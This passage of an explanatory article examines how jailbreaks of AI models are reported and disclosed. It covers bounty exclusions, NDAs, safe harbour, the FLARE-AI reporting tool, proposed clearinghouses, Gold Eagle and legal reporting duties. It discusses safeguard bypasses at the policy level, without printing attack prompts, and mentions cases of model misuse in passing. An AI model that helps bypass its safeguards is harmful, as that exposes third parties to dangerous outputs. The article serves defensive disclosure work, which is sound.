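The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grades cover much more than disclosure, which may explain why Google got the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have jailbreak bounties.

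### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google's AI bug bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company defines, but sends problems with harmful content to other channels. Piao and colleagues quote two of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Google has also said that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

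The first reason makes sense if the programme is meant to protect Google's users from each other. But it is a poor guide to the harm, which usually falls on someone outside the conversation.

Google is probably right that it can't prevent every jailbreak, but fixing individual ones can still help. For example, the public ChatGPT jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested became far less effective after an update to GPT-3.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

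A better argument for Google's position is that an open channel could attract huge numbers of trivial reports. Google could limit these by accepting only reports of universal jailbreaks for a few severe harms.

At present, a user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint with Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both. The feedback button provided no acknowledgement or way to follow up, and the legal form carried a warning that Google might take no action. Both let them report only a particular answer, not the jailbreak method that Google's engineers would need to know.

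### Confidentiality agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to require non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in their CBRN bounties, since a participant who posted a working jailbreak before the fix could help someone build a weapon.

The disagreement is about how much the nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) cover and for how long. Anthropic's NDA covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. An ordinary software embargo ends after a few months, and the researcher can usually tell other affected companies before then. Under these NDAs, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT may need permission to report it to both companies.

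Anthropic has published detailed results from its own bounties, so the NDAs don't keep everything secret, but Anthropic decides what to publish. A participant who thinks the company has underrated a jailbreak can't show it to an independent expert without Anthropic's consent.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to narrow the confidentiality agreements. Participants would keep exact prompts and harmful answers confidential, but could describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. These narrower agreements would preserve most of the safety benefit, though a general description might still give a skilled attacker ideas.

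Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid reports. A developer that records a danger and doesn't fix it gives future plaintiffs evidence of negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this could explain some of the silence, and note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability, then later backed away from it. Supporting the bill shows concern about liability, but it isn't evidence that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

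### Safe harbour for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that did not. But a safe harbour normally covers only research that the policy allows, so someone looking for jailbreaks may have no protection if the policy excludes them.

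*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and others, proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and protect researchers from losing their accounts. The account protection matters because a company can stop a project by closing an account, without threatening to sue. Testing whether a fix works may take hundreds of forbidden requests, which automatic monitoring is designed to detect.

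One developer's promise can't bind prosecutors or other developers. The operators of GTG-1002 claimed to be doing legitimate testing, so the promise also needs conditions that a criminal can't meet just by making that claim. A developer could ask researchers to register, use their own accounts, avoid real targets and promptly report what they find. Whatever they said about their motives, the Storm-2139 defendants would not have met these conditions because they used stolen keys.

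### Proposals for a shared system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes that researchers use standard report forms and follow agreed rules of conduct. It asks developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour. It also calls for infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw affects.

FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool, is an attempt to build part of that infrastructure. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The existing forms they studied had between seven and 53 fields and often lacked fields for details that developers need, such as whether someone used Claude through its website or another company's product.

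FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual material depicting children?

The answers determine what the form asks next. If the answer to the third question is yes, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Only six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can have up to 30. The tool then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the affected models. It keeps no copy by default. The researcher can download the file and send it personally, or have FLARE-AI send it to chosen developers, agencies and databases.

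This would save a researcher from filling in five forms about one jailbreak. It wouldn't oblige the recipients to act, and Google could still decide the jailbreak was outside its programme. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Sending a jailbreak report to many recipients makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking the jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). For a dangerous jailbreak, it would be safer to send the full prompt only to developers whose models it affects, and a summary to everyone else.

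Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, verify the identity of submitters, and rate each jailbreak with help from outside specialists. It would notify affected developers and government bodies at the same time, set an embargo, and later help the finder publish. It would also pay bounties from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

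An independent rating would address the conflict of interest developers have when they grade their own failures. The statistics would also let customers compare companies. But a developer with a poor record would have the most to lose by joining, and a voluntary clearinghouse couldn't force it to fix anything. A large collection of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves.

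Developers can take some steps without a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish their grading criteria, let independent experts hear appeals, and share jailbreak data. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, but outsiders don't know how much they use it.

In a September 2025 blog post, *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI considered how to adapt software disclosure to AI. They see promise in disclosure programmes and bounties for "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks, but warn that developers need good security practices first. This is sensible, because a company that can't reproduce or sort the reports it already receives gains little by inviting more.

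The centre also helped write CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide to conventional programmes. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* describes the guide's advice on setting the scope of testing and handling reports. Much of this would also suit a jailbreak programme, but the guide's advice on assigning CVE numbers would be harder to apply.

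### Who can act on the information?

Publishing everything, keeping everything secret and publishing after a deadline all have defenders. The best choice depends on what the information is and who can use it.

| Information | Who can use it for defence | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts and harmful answers | Developers of affected models | An attack to copy and possibly dangerous instructions |
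| A general description of the method | Those developers, other developers and researchers | An idea that may still take skill to use |
| The jailbreak's existence, severity and whether a fix exists | Businesses that use the model, governments and the public | Very little |

The main argument for immediate full publication is that it puts pressure on a developer that ignores reports. It also reaches every other developer at once and lets independent researchers check the claim. But it gives everyone a prompt they can copy, when only a few companies can change the affected models. Full publication is hard to justify for a jailbreak that gives reliable help with weapons, even when the developer has behaved badly. The researcher could instead publish only that the jailbreak exists and show the evidence to a government laboratory.

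Publishing a minor jailbreak, such as one that makes a chatbot swear, is less risky. So is publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model, because attackers can often remove the guardrails anyway, although the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Permanent secrecy works only if nobody else finds the same attack. Within weeks of Nasr and colleagues' discovery, several other people independently found the trick that made ChatGPT reveal training data. If criminals already know a jailbreak, secrecy mainly keeps it from other developers and from businesses that could limit what their assistants do. Governments also can't judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate if they hear only about its successes.

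Timed disclosure gives developers a chance to act before a jailbreak is published and a reason not to delay. But the deadlines used for software may be too long or too short for language models. They may be too long when a filter update is enough, because a developer can sometimes make one within days and its customers don't have to install anything. They may be too short for a deeper weakness, which can remain after the deadline, as it did on some of the systems from which Ahmed and colleagues extracted books.

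Deadlines are therefore more useful when they are set separately for each kind of information. The affected developers should get the full jailbreak immediately, and a government body should be told about a severe one without waiting for a fix. After the embargo, the researcher could describe the method and how the developer responded, but withhold any prompt that still gives dangerous help. Wei and colleagues took a similar approach in 2023. It would still be hard to decide which descriptions are general enough to be safe. An independent coordinator would judge this better than a company with a reputation to protect.

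### The US clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

The US government now has an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but it wasn't designed for jailbreaks. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon 30 days to set it up. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and help distribute patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks or provide a safe harbour for people who look for them.

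The White House announced Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, on 14 July. AI models can now find so many software flaws that people risk wasting time on duplicates. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that government and industry engineers were to decide together which flaws to fix first. The White House wouldn't name the companies involved.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle checks reports produced with AI and removes duplicates before disclosure through VINCE, an online system run by CERT/CC's parent institute. People should still send ordinary reports directly to VINCE. *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, by the law firm Steptoe, adds that anyone can use VINCE and remain anonymous.

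Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a way to coordinate repairs rather than require them. Senator Warner argued that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that Trump's AI order balanced innovation and safety well. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

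Someone could try to report a jailbreak through VINCE, since CERT/CC has published notes on jailbreaks before. Gold Eagle itself is more likely to receive the results of a jailbreak, such as a flaw that a jailbroken model found in the software that runs a power station. Gold Eagle could help the software's maker fix the flaw, but the model's developer would still need to hear about the jailbreak some other way.

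When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. This could prevent a repeat of June, when it was Amazon that told the government about a bypass. But the promise is voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley advised companies to check whether the act covered what they planned to share through Gold Eagle, and whether a contract could protect them if it didn't. Coverage would be particularly uncertain for a jailbreak that produces harmful text without attacking a computer.

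### What the law requires developers to report

Most legal reporting duties begin only after somebody has exploited a flaw or suffered harm. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, manufacturers of covered digital products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. They won't need a coordinated disclosure policy until 11 December 2027.

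If a researcher reports a jailbreak privately and nobody else has used it, it is not an actively exploited vulnerability. Even if criminals were using it, regulators would still have to decide whether the chatbot was a covered product and whether bypassing its guardrails counted as exploiting a vulnerability.

Longpre and colleagues also mention Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, meaning events that cause harm, such as a death or serious disruption to infrastructure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These are mainly events such as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights, or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a successful jailbreak in a test would not normally qualify.

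The finder and the developer make most decisions about an unused jailbreak. A law could require developers to report severe jailbreaks before anyone uses them, but it would need a definition of "severe" that doesn't depend entirely on the developer's rating. It would also need to name an agency that can store working attacks securely and has the expertise to test them.
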